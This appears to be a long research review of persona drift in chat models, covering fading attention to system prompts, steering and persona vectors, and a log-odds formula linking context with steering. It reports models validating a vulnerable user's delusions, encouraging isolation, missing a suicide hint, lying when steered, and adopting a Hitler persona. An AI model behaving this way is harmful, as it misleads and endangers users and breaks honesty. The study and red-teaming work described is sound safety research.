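A low projection is a concern only if it comes with bad behaviour. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 openings. They followed each opening with 440 harmful requests, one at a time, and recorded how often the model complied. Openings that put the model further from the Assistant led to more harmful replies, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

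Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, here 15 to 27%, so most of the difference between openings comes from something else. Little of it can be chance, since each rate is based on 440 replies. Much of it seems to depend on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Models near the Assistant end very rarely give harmful answers.

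This is a problem for setting the steering strength by matching a drifted model's projection. A steered model could match that projection exactly and still resemble the angel when the conversation had produced something closer to the demon.

The experiment also used two-turn conversations with an assigned role, so the correlation may not hold for drift that occurs without one. Lu and colleagues offer a few case studies of such drift, in which a person or another model played a user who might bring out bad behaviour. In one, a user discussed AI consciousness with Qwen. Qwen hedged at first, but its projection fell as the user kept pushing. By the time the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen was affirming the user's theories and reassuring the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

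In another conversation, a user was afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen gradually presented itself as a permanent companion, supported the user's withdrawal from other people, and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In both cases the projection fell as the replies got worse. But Lu and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so the two cases can't show how often a low projection in a long conversation goes with harm.

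### Attention to the instructions fades

An older explanation concerns the instructions at the start of a conversation. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. In every round, the researchers swapped the latest message for a test question, and a short program scored whether the reply followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less as the rounds went on and gradually began to follow each other's.

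Li and colleagues suspected that the model was paying less attention to its system prompt. Attention weights sum to one, so every new token competes with the old ones for a share. If all tokens had equal weight, instructions of P tokens would receive

> P / (P + t)

of the attention after t further tokens. A 200-token prompt would get 20% after another 800 tokens and only 1% after 20,000. The stored token states for the prompt are still there and unchanged, but they contribute less to each new token.

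Real attention is not uniform. Li and colleagues plotted the share of attention going to the system prompt in one attention head (one of the many parallel comparisons in a layer) of the smaller LLaMA2-7B. The share stayed nearly flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. They write that this shows only that fading attention and drift occur together. The plot also covers only one head, in a different model from the one whose drift they had measured.

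They then raised the prompt's share of attention by replacing a share π with π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its instructions better but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt worked better in the later turns. More attention to the instructions helped here, but that doesn't show that a loss of attention caused the drift, because stronger instructions might help whatever the cause.

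Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, provides better evidence that attention is involved in how a prompt fades. Xiang gave small Pythia and Qwen2.5 models two different prompts followed by exactly the same text, written by people. Any difference in the activations on that text had to come from the prompts. Beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to

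> t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves between a fifth and just over a quarter of the difference. Two unrelated sentences faded about as fast as two sentences that differed by one word.

Xiang also boosted attention to the prompt by just enough to cancel the dilution that uniform attention would cause. After this correction, α in a trained model fell to between 0.11 and 0.29, so most of the fading disappeared. This is evidence that dilution causes the trace of a prompt to fade. It is weaker evidence about whether a large chat model will stop following detailed instructions, since the prompts were only about a sentence long and the text after them ran to about 2,000 tokens at most.

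In a real conversation, a prompt can also act through the replies it has already shaped. A model told to speak French fills the conversation with French, and later tokens can attend to that text instead of the instruction. Xiang found that the trace of the prompt's language faded when the text was held fixed, but that the language could still be identified from what the models wrote freely. An instruction might therefore keep influencing replies after the model has stopped attending to it. A reply that breaks character also becomes part of the text that later replies follow, so small lapses could compound.

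When Xiang tried the boost in multi-turn conversations, the models tended to follow their instructions more closely. But a boost that grew with the length of the conversation did no better than a constant one of the same average size, so the benefit seems to come from extra attention in general rather than from undoing its decline. This leaves the same doubt as the experiment by Li and colleagues.

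Attention weights are also a poor guide to influence. Trained models often put a lot of weight on the first token or on punctuation, where it carries little information about the prompt. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The scrambled message attracted the most attention but had no effect on behaviour. A falling attention share is therefore weak evidence of declining influence unless the researcher also changes the attention and observes what happens.

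The two explanations can overlap. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), models that use software tools had stored notes about the user in their context. When those notes were biased, the models attended more to them and less to the user's request and the tool description. Their activations also moved in the same direction as under an explicit instruction to behave that way. Replacing words in the notes that overlapped with the task reduced the change in behaviour from 0.331 to 0.237, so shared vocabulary explained some of the change but not most of it.

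### Which explanation fits which kind of drift

The models in Lu and colleagues' conversations had no system prompt, so fading instructions cannot be the main reason they left the Assistant persona. A model's own early replies might have kept it in character for a while before their influence faded. But long coding conversations don't drift as much as therapy-like ones, and filler text doesn't cause as much drift as a real coding session. Length alone therefore cannot explain the drift, and the content of the conversation must be part of the explanation.

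Neither explanation accounts well for changed beliefs. If the model were only losing track of its instructions, it should fall back on the opinions it learned in training, but the models that read political texts moved towards the politics of those texts. A text might pull a model towards a character who holds its views. The Assistant Axis would be a poor way to detect this, because it separates the Assistant from other characters and doesn't separate political characters from each other.

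Fading attention fits the loss of an assigned role better, since models slipped out of character while the instruction was still in their input. Conversation length is not the only factor, though, because models slipped faster when the user wanted practical help. This would be expected from the results on the Assistant Axis, since practical requests keep a model near the Assistant end or bring it back there.

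Experiments with reminders give the attention account some support. Ding and colleagues compared a reminder in a recent exchange with the same statement about the model's identity in the system prompt. The recent version worked better on all four Claude models they tested, with average scores of 3.00 against 2.57 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. But it also included a sample answer, which may account for part of the advantage. Leins and colleagues repeated the role description to the simulated ADHD student, which only slowed the decline. Each repetition lasted for a single reply, though, so the experiment did not fully test the effect of constant attention to the role.

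If a model loses its role mainly because its attention to the system prompt fades, testers could lower that attention or delete part of the prompt, which would imitate the cause more directly than adding a steering vector. They could then check whether the model slips out of character in the same way as it does after 100 rounds.

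## What a steering vector does inside the model

Most steering vectors come from a few hundred short replies that a model wrote when instructed to show some trait. A tester who adds such a vector instead of running a fifty-turn conversation assumes that the model's activations are similar whether it was instructed to show the trait or developed it gradually without being told to.

### How researchers make a vector

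Chen and colleagues automated the procedure in 2025 and called the result a persona vector. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the steps. The experimenter starts with the name and a short description of a trait, such as flattery. A language model turns these into pairs of system prompts, one asking for the trait and one suppressing it. The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. The experimenter averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each reply, and subtracts:

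> steering vector = mean over replies with the trait − mean over replies without it

A typical set-up uses five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which gives 200 replies per trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) also uses this set-up.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, the first rising with flattery and the second with excitable language. Two flattering replies have average activations of (5, 3) and (7, 5), and two plain ones have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The group means are (6, 4) and (2, 2), so the steering vector is the difference, (4, 2). Adding it at a strength of 0.5 moves an activation of (2, 3) to (4, 4). The model now flatters more but also sounds more excitable, because the flattering replies happened to be more excitable too, and subtracting the means keeps every average difference between the groups.

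Experimenters usually choose the layer by trying several and keeping the one where steering works best. Izawa and colleagues steered at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B for most traits and at layer 16 in Llama 3.1 8B. This method selects a layer by how steering there affects the text, so a long conversation may well act on the model at other layers.

Steering strengths are hard to compare across studies. A strength of 2 means little without knowing the vector's length and how many layers receive it. Experimenters also differ in whether they steer only the reply or the prompt as well.

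### What the source replies leave out

The method has changed little since 2025. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) again uses five prompts on each side and 20 questions, and limits replies to 256 tokens. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) replaces role-play with 200 pairs of sentences per trait, matched for length and topic, but single sentences resemble a long conversation even less than short replies do. The Assistant Axis also comes from answers to single questions, and Lu and colleagues suggest using multi-turn conversations in future.

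How much this matters depends on whether a trait looks the same inside the model with and without an instruction to show it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested this for lying in Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive. Others only described a situation in which deception would be useful, and a second model sorted the replies into honest and deceptive. Luikham computed a direction for deception from each set.

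The two directions, measured on the replies, had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication (stating something false) and 0.44 for omission (leaving out something important). Unrelated directions would give about 0.01, so the kinds of deception these two represent have something in common. But even at 0.52, only about a quarter of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

The directions also had different effects when used as steering vectors. Luikham scaled them to the same length and added each one to the model's activations while it answered prompts that contained an incentive but no instruction. The table gives the judge's average deception score, on a scale from 0 to 100.

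| | Unsteered | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from unprompted deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |

For fabrication, the instructed vector had by far the larger effect. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the model's activations, so a vector made from it produces more dramatic behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the model rarely fabricated without an instruction, so the other vector was based on fewer examples. If Luikham is right, vectors made from role-play would tend to exaggerate a trait compared with its unprompted form.

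These steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the two directions barely overlapped at layer 35, with a cosine similarity of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, where the overlap may be different, but two quite different vectors seem able to make the same model lie.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that seven kinds of prompt gave Llama 2 7B vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well. So the fact that a vector produces flattery is weak evidence that long conversations shift the model's activations in the same direction.

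### Reading a trait before the reply

Persona vectors can also measure traits. Lambert writes that projecting the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the vector predicts how strongly the next reply will show the trait. If that held in long conversations, a tester could check for drift at turn fifty without generating a reply, and could set the steering strength to match the drift.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested how well the projection tracked the level of a trait requested in a system prompt. They had another model write 25 system prompts per trait for Llama 3.2 3B, requesting levels from 1 to 5. The share of variance explained was 73 to 90% for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity, 56 to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination (making things up).

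These figures probably overstate the fit a little, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best average fit on the same prompts. More importantly, they compared the projection with the request in the prompt rather than with the model's reply, and a model asked for strong empathy can still write a cold reply. They also noticed that shorter prompts gave larger scores even when the content was equivalent, so a projection might change between turn 1 and turn 50 partly because the text got longer.

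Luikham's results raise the more basic doubt that the prediction may work well mainly when the trait is explicit in the prompt. A classifier trained on the last token of the prompt predicted unprompted deception with 53% accuracy, after adjusting for unequal group sizes, when guessing would give 50%. On the tokens of the reply, accuracy was 93%. A drifted conversation is a mixed case, since nobody has asked for the behaviour but the model's earlier replies may already display it.

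### Which behaviours a vector can produce

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with ordinary prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts told the model what to be. A judge model scored how well the replies showed each behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
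| Misaligned behaviour, such as manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift general dispositions but can't supply the knowledge that a particular character needs. This is plausible for Marie Curie. Adding the same vector at every token can make replies more earnest or more scientific, but it isn't obvious how it could make the model bring up radium at the right moment.

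The result for character types is less certain. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, character types reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of their order in the table. Public figures did worst in both analyses.

This suggests that a vector could imitate drift that makes a model warmer, more agreeable or less careful with facts. It would do worse where the conversation has built up a specific character. Over forty turns, for example, a user and a chatbot may have developed a name for the chatbot, a shared history and private jokes. The drifted model has those details in its context, but a model steered at turn one does not. The Qwen model's promise to a frightened user that it would always be there depended little on such details, so a vector might reproduce it fairly closely.

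The table also doesn't show how steering affected the rest of the reply. Across all trials, steered replies scored 44 out of 100 for relevance to the question, compared with 79 and 82 for prompting in the two models tested. They scored 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. A model that has drifted in a conversation about grief usually still responds to what the user wrote, so a steered model that changes the subject is a poor substitute even if its trait score matches.

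Greater strength doesn't solve this. In the same experiments, the trait score rose at low strengths, peaked, and then fell, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Lambert, however, cites a study by Feng and colleagues in which personality scores rose almost in a straight line with strength for nine of ten vectors. But *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a finding that personality directions are good for measuring traits and less good for steering. Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences in the range of strengths tested, because the rising part of a curve can look straight by itself.

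### When steering fails or does too much

Even a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on particular inputs. Braun studied what predicts these failures, using 36 sets of questions with two possible answers. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences in activations between positive and negative examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Braun argues that when these conditions fail, the behaviour probably doesn't correspond to a single direction, which changing the steering strength can't fix.

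Bas and Novak found no relationship between the separation of the two groups and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). This apparent contradiction may not be real, because they measured separation as the distance between the groups' averages. Two groups can have distant averages and still overlap heavily if the replies within each group vary a lot.

Braun's checks would be useful for drift. A tester could subtract early activations from late ones in each transcript of a long conversation, then check whether the differences point in a similar direction. If the directions vary widely, a single vector is unlikely to reproduce drift reliably.

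Steering can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and measured how this training shifted its activations on 6,000 coding requests. They then added the average shift to the activations of the original model, which had almost never complied with harmful requests. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers to many kinds of requests, including ones about disinformation and illegal goods, and overall did so more often than the model trained on insecure code. As steering strength increased, the rate of these answers rose, then fell as the output degenerated.

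These vectors came from a model that had learned to do something harmful, so a vector for warmth or humour need not have the same effect. But they show that a vector made from one narrow task can affect much more than that task. If a tester adds a flattery vector and the model also helps with fraud, the vector itself may have weakened the model's refusals. The test would therefore not show that models which become flattering over a long conversation also start helping with fraud.

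Random vectors of the same size are a useful control here, because without them a tester would credit the deception vectors with changes that a random vector also produces. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which random vectors made a model comply with more harmful requests. In Luikham's experiment, random vectors turned 35% of fabricated answers into honest ones, compared with 97% for the instructed vector and 86% for the unprompted one.

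Some of the damage depends on where the vector is added. Izawa and colleagues found that steering a model towards an unusual trait, such as malice, degraded its coherence faster than steering it towards neutral behaviour. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge mostly didn't reflect this, changing by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths that made the model's prose incoherent. When they steered only three attention heads in a single layer, they produced the trait with much less loss of coherence. Garbled text from a steered model may therefore result from a crude intervention, and doesn't by itself show that steering and drift have different causes.

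### A direct attempt at a stand-in

In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) use steering to stand in for behaviour that emerges over long conversations. They note that harmful relationships between people and chatbots may take months to develop, and build "Dark" models that behave harmfully from the start. Their vectors cover up to eight traits that appear when a chatbot supports someone badly in a crisis, such as treating a person's talk of ending things as normal.

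Even a single vector made the replies incoherent at a strength of 2.0. To combine several, Chia and colleagues recorded the model's activations on 500 prompts and found the main directions in which they varied. They then removed the part of each steering vector that lay outside those directions. In the two-dimensional example, if ordinary activations varied only in the first number, the vector (4, 2) would become (4, 0). With the trimmed vectors at strengths of 1.0 to 1.5, the model gave readable replies, and a judge model rated them more harmful than the unsteered model's across all categories of crisis.

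However, the 500 prompts were not long conversations. If activations late in a conversation vary in ways they don't on short prompts, the trimming could remove the part of a vector that resembles drift.

Chia and colleagues also chose the harmful traits in advance and selected settings that produced them. Their models are therefore good illustrations of what a harmful chatbot writes, but not independent evidence of which harms a long conversation would bring out. They also optimised and tested their protective system prompts on these steered models, so we don't yet know whether the prompts would help a model that had drifted over a long conversation.

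### Steered and drifted replies on one axis

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis both to observe drift and to steer the same models. They picked 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which a model normally plays while still calling itself an AI. They prompted each model with one of these roles, asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?", and steered it away from the Assistant.

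Slight steering made the models more likely to adopt their assigned role fully. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an economist, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma 2 27B tended to choose nonhuman names and identities, while Llama 3.3 70B chose human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Stronger steering led to mystical, theatrical prose. For example, Llama, in the role of a planner, gave its name as Ka'zion after "pausing to gaze into the whispers of the cosmos".

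The drifted conversations were also low on the axis, but their main symptom was uncritical validation of a vulnerable user. Some of their replies resembled the steered ones. Llama told its user that it had never interacted with anyone like them, which invents a small piece of biography, and Qwen called its user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", which has some of the grandeur of the steered replies. Only the steered models claimed a birthplace, though, and they had no distressed user to validate.

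The prompts could account for much of this difference. Giving a model a role and asking about its origins encourages it to invent a past. In one published example, Llama introduced itself as Ethan Thompson, a strategic planner, even without steering. The drifted models had no assigned role and were talking to someone who wanted agreement.

Ding and colleagues asked drifted coding models personal questions, which comes closer to a fair comparison. Naming a favourite programming language is also a claim to a personal life, though a far more modest one than claiming a childhood in Brazil. Those models weren't given a role to play either, so the comparison is still imperfect.

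Steering strength could explain the mysticism. Drift may correspond to weak steering, and the mystical prose may appear only at strengths that conversations don't reach. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports this pattern for models that play the user. Moderate steering towards the user role made their style and their tendency to leave a conversation more realistic, while stronger steering exaggerated both. Steering mostly affected whether the simulated user left and had little effect on when, and the models matched the exact turn at most 5.9% of the time.

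That user vector points away from traits such as "helpful" and "explanatory", so steering with it also pushes the model partly away from the Assistant. Yet the model then acts like someone who loses interest and leaves, with no sign of a ghost or an oracle. The effect seems to depend on what the vector points toward as well as how far it moves the model from the Assistant. The far end of the Assistant Axis is the average of a few hundred characters, including bards and ghosts, rather than any particular one, and is also associated with being enigmatic and dramatic.

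*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers a possible reason for the theatrical style. It finds that some features tied to storytelling, where features are directions that a separate network extracts from a model's activations, also move the model from the Assistant towards role-play. If role-play and fiction rely on some of the same features, pushing a model away from the Assistant may also push it towards writing stories. But a long conversation with a lonely user could lower the projection on the axis without making the model write fiction.

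The most serious possibility for the tester is that the conversation changes how readily the model agrees with the user through some other direction, and the fall on the Assistant Axis only accompanies that change. In Lu and colleagues' tests, steering towards the Assistant substantially reduced harmful replies, which suggests that position on the axis influences harmful behaviour. Steering away raised the success of jailbreaks only slightly, but they already succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, which left limited room for an increase. The Assistant end of the axis is also associated with being "grounded", and a less grounded model might well stop questioning a user's delusions.

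The prompts seem to be the most likely source of the invented biographies, and excessive steering strength the most likely source of the mysticism. Neither explains why drifted models validate their users, because nobody steered these models away from the Assistant during a conversation with a distressed user. The missing comparison would take little work. A tester could find the steering strength that gives a fresh reply the same projection as a drifted one, then send the distressed user's last message to the steered model and ask the drifted model where it came from.

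## The case for a shared cause: one belief moved by context and by steering

If steering and a long context act on the same internal variable, a tester should be able to substitute one for the other, with a certain steering strength having the same effect as a certain number of turns. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, November 2025, revised March 2026) derives a formula for converting between the two.

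One account treats a persona as a hypothesis about who is speaking and assumes that a language model has a degree of belief in it. This belief is a probability that describes how strongly the model's computation favours the persona, and doesn't imply that the model holds opinions. In this account, examples in the context add evidence for the persona, while steering changes the prior, which is the probability before any evidence. A doctor reasons similarly about flu. The season sets the prior and each symptom adds evidence, so a patient with few symptoms in January may be as likely to have flu as one with many symptoms in July.

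### Deriving the formula

The derivation uses log odds. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. Log odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Their advantage is that evidence adds up. By Bayes' rule,

> log odds after the context = log prior odds + log (probability of the context if the persona is speaking ÷ its probability if not)

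The last term is the evidence. Suppose the context contains N questions, each with the answer the persona would give. Bigelow and colleagues assume that every answer that doesn't fit a hypothesis lowers that hypothesis's log probability by the same amount. The persona fits all N answers and the alternative fits none, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N.

In practice, later examples change a model's behaviour less than early ones. Following earlier work, Bigelow and colleagues assume that the nth example contributes about A × n^(−α), where A sets the size of the contribution and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast it shrinks. Adding up the contributions of N examples gives approximately

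> evidence = γ × N^(1 − α), with γ = A / (1 − α)

If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N, so it takes four times as many examples to double it.

For steering, they assume that a model represents the persona as a direction, and that the log odds rise in a straight line with the activation's projection on it. Adding a vector along that direction raises the projection by a fixed amount, and therefore the log odds too, whatever the context contains. This is why they describe steering as a change in the prior. The full formula is

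> log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1 − α)

Here m is the steering strength, and a is how much the log odds rise per unit of strength. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, which is strongly negative for a persona the model normally rejects. Researchers estimate a, b, γ and α from the model's answers. The probability of the persona's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)), which follows an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise.

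The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero. Solving for N gives the crossover:

> N* = (−(a·m + b) / γ)^(1 / (1 − α))

If a·m + b is already zero or more, no examples are needed.

The table shows the probability of the persona's answer when b = −6, γ = 1.5, α = 0.5 and a = 2. These values are invented for illustration.

| Examples in context | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
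|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 16 | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| 36 | 95% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| **Crossover N\*** | 16 | about 7 | about 2 | 0 |

Steering at m = 3 has the same effect as 16 examples, since both add 6 to the log odds. The table also shows that a test in a fresh chat can be misleading. Steering at m = 1 always adds 2 to the log odds, but this raises the probability by less than two percentage points with no examples and by 38 points after 16 examples.

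### The experiment

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that chat models normally reject: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they showed the model 1,000 statements and asked whether it would say each one, yes or no. The persona would answer "yes" to half and "no" to the other half, so a vector that merely made the model say "yes" more often would not, on average, have made its answers match the persona's any better.

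They put between 0 and 128 questions in the context, each with the persona's answer, and then asked a new one. At each of 25 context lengths, they drew 100 random sets of examples and averaged the model's probability of giving the persona's answer. They repeated this at 29 steering strengths, which gave 725 averages for each persona and model, and fitted the formula's four constants to those averages.

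To test the formula, the researchers left out the results for two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual values.

| Model | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

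The larger Llama 3.1 70B also reached a correlation of 0.98 for the probabilities, although it took on the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news, and 0.87 for traits that models readily accept, such as an interest in science.

The results are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the correlations for probabilities somewhat overstate the fit. Many of the averages lie close to 100%, where any S-shaped curve with roughly the right crossover would fit. The crossovers are a harder test. The missing strengths were also close to strengths in the fitted data, and the fit always included the full range of context lengths. To skip long conversations, a tester would instead need to predict the effect of long contexts from short ones plus steering.

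The formula also works only at moderate steering strengths. In Llama 3.1 8B, it held up to about 3 in either direction for the first three personas and 1.5 for the other two. At much higher strengths, the answers approached 50/50, even after many examples of the persona. A vector could therefore stop working before it is strong enough to replace a long context.

In some models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent beliefs non-linearly, that their method may have produced poor vectors, or that the models may not represent the concept. So a tester can't assume that steering a new model by some amount will match the effect of a given amount of context.

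Another result is harder to reconcile with a single belief. Bigelow and colleagues made their ordinary vectors from single questions with contrasting answers. They made others from questions that followed several examples, which should have given the model more evidence about the persona. When scaled to the same length, these vectors worked less well than the ordinary ones, though the scaling removed some of their effect because they were originally longer. A single example before the question was enough to change the vector's direction sharply. Bigelow and colleagues do not explain the finding.

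### What additivity can and cannot show

The data support the claim that the effects of steering and context add up in log odds. This doesn't show that both effects pass through one belief, because two separate causes that combine only at the answer can add up in the same way.

To choose between "yes" and "no", a language model gives each word a score, and the log odds are the difference between the two scores. Apart from a final rescaling, the scores depend linearly on the last activation, which is the sum of what all the layers have added. Suppose one part of the network detects the pattern in the earlier answers and adds 3 to the score difference, while the steering vector acts through another part to make callous statements more acceptable and adds 2. The log odds rise by 5, just as they would if a single belief had moved by 3 and then by 2. Similarly, medical statisticians often use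 formulas in which age and smoking each add to the log odds of a heart attack, although ageing and smoking are different processes.

Additivity is evidence against some other explanations. If steering mainly made the model more sensitive to the examples, it would increase γ, and steering's effect on the log odds would grow with the number of examples. If steering overrode the context, examples would matter less in a strongly steered model. The additive model fits closely, so large effects of either kind are unlikely at moderate steering strengths.

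A bigger limitation is that the experiment measures one answer at a time. Any single output can be summarised by one number, however many causes it has. The case for a shared belief would be stronger if the same exchange rate between examples and steering strength held for several behaviours. In the illustration, 16 examples and a steering strength of 3 each produce the persona's answer half the time. If one belief in a psychopathic persona controls the model's conduct generally, the two should also produce equally callous advice to a grieving user, which the yes-or-no answers don't measure.

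Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits the raw data. A smooth average curve could come from prompts that each switch abruptly, but at different points. The formula is therefore more useful for estimating how often a model gives a certain answer than for predicting when a particular conversation will go wrong.

### From demonstrated answers to unprompted drift

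In the experiment, every earlier answer in the context already came from the persona. Drift starts differently, because the model's first replies come from the Assistant. The derivation covers mixed contexts as well, by counting answers that fit the persona as evidence for it and the rest as evidence against:

> evidence = γ × N^(−α) × (answers that fit − answers that don't)

With the illustrative numbers, 16 answers from the persona add 6 to the log odds. If four of the answers come from the Assistant instead, the 16 together add only 3, and if all 16 do, they subtract 6. The formula therefore predicts that the Assistant persona becomes more stable with every reply in an ordinary conversation. This prediction fits Lu and colleagues' coding and writing conversations, but not their therapy-like ones.

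To explain those, the user's messages have to count as evidence too. This is plausible. In the text that models learn from, people often confide in friends, so a confession could be evidence that the other speaker is a friend. Once the model has written one reply in a friend's voice, that reply adds further evidence. A more general formula would replace the smooth curve with a separate contribution e from each message:

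> log odds = a·m + b + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N

Each e can be positive or negative, so researchers can make the formula fit almost any conversation unless they can estimate the contributions beforehand.

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) write in *Stories in Space* that evidence varies enormously from text to text, which makes its accumulation difficult to model directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories and asked it after every sentence to rate how happy, sad or angry the story was so far. In one story, the happiness rating dropped when the hero fell into a hole and recovered when he rescued some frightened creatures trapped there. A tester therefore can't expect to predict the crossover in a real conversation by counting turns.

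Steering still shifted the ratings, but it also changed the ratings for related emotions. A vector for sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The ratings describe a story rather than the model's own persona, but steering one personality trait could similarly affect related traits.

Some drift starts abruptly, as the belief formula predicts. Ding and colleagues, for example, measured an early jump in Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is only weak support for the formula, because the model may just have detected what kind of session it was in.

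### Harmless facts that bring out a harmful persona

Contexts that contain no example of the behaviour in question give better support for a shared cause. The idea comes from work on training. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were in the 19th century on unrelated topics, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. They call such a broad change from narrow data weird generalisation.

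In a February 2026 post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues produced the same kind of change without any training. They filled the context with questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, each harmless on its own, such as his birthplace in Austria near the German border. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B for its name, parents, and place and year of birth. With about six facts in the context, the model identified as Hitler half the time. As the number of facts grew, this share rose along the S-shaped curve of the belief formula.

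The model's answers to five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, also became less aligned, with a judge model's score for them falling from about 92 to 53 out of 100. Across a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. GPT-4.1 identified as Hitler up to about 90% of the time, but its alignment score on the five questions stayed between 70 and 80.

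This is the strongest reply to the objections above. None of the facts expressed a view about ruling the world, so the model can't have copied its answers from them. The claimed identity and the harmful views also changed together, as they would if both came from a single belief in a persona. However, Berczi and colleagues varied only the context, and had not yet carried out their plan to look for a matching direction in the activations. Their results suggest that context can act through something as broad as a persona, but don't show whether steering acts through the same thing.

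Other datasets, containing facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, caused essentially no change of persona even with up to 90 examples in the context, although Betley and colleagues had obtained one by training on the bird names. Berczi and colleagues suggest that context can bring out only a coherent character that is common in the training data, such as a famous person. This seems reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and testing it properly would require an independent way to tell which characters a model knows well. If it is right, the belief formula should apply better to drift towards a familiar figure, such as a devoted friend, than to a character that a user and a chatbot have invented together.

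In another experiment, Berczi and colleagues mixed facts about Hitler, enclosed in special markers, with ordinary AI answers that had no markers. The model then answered as Hitler almost every time the next question had the markers, but stayed closer to the Assistant when it didn't. Moving the markers to the ordinary answers reversed the pattern. The context had in effect set a separate belief for each kind of question. The formula doesn't allow steering to do this, because a steering vector adds the same a·m to the log odds of both. Steering could reproduce at most the part of such a change that is common to all questions.

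Berczi and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on the facts about Hitler, then tried to restore its alignment by putting ordinary AI answers in the context. These answers recovered 68% of the lost alignment after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five. Berczi and colleagues think training had shifted the prior so far that the evidence in the context could no longer outweigh it. The result fits the belief account, but as with steering, it could also come from two separate influences on the same answers.

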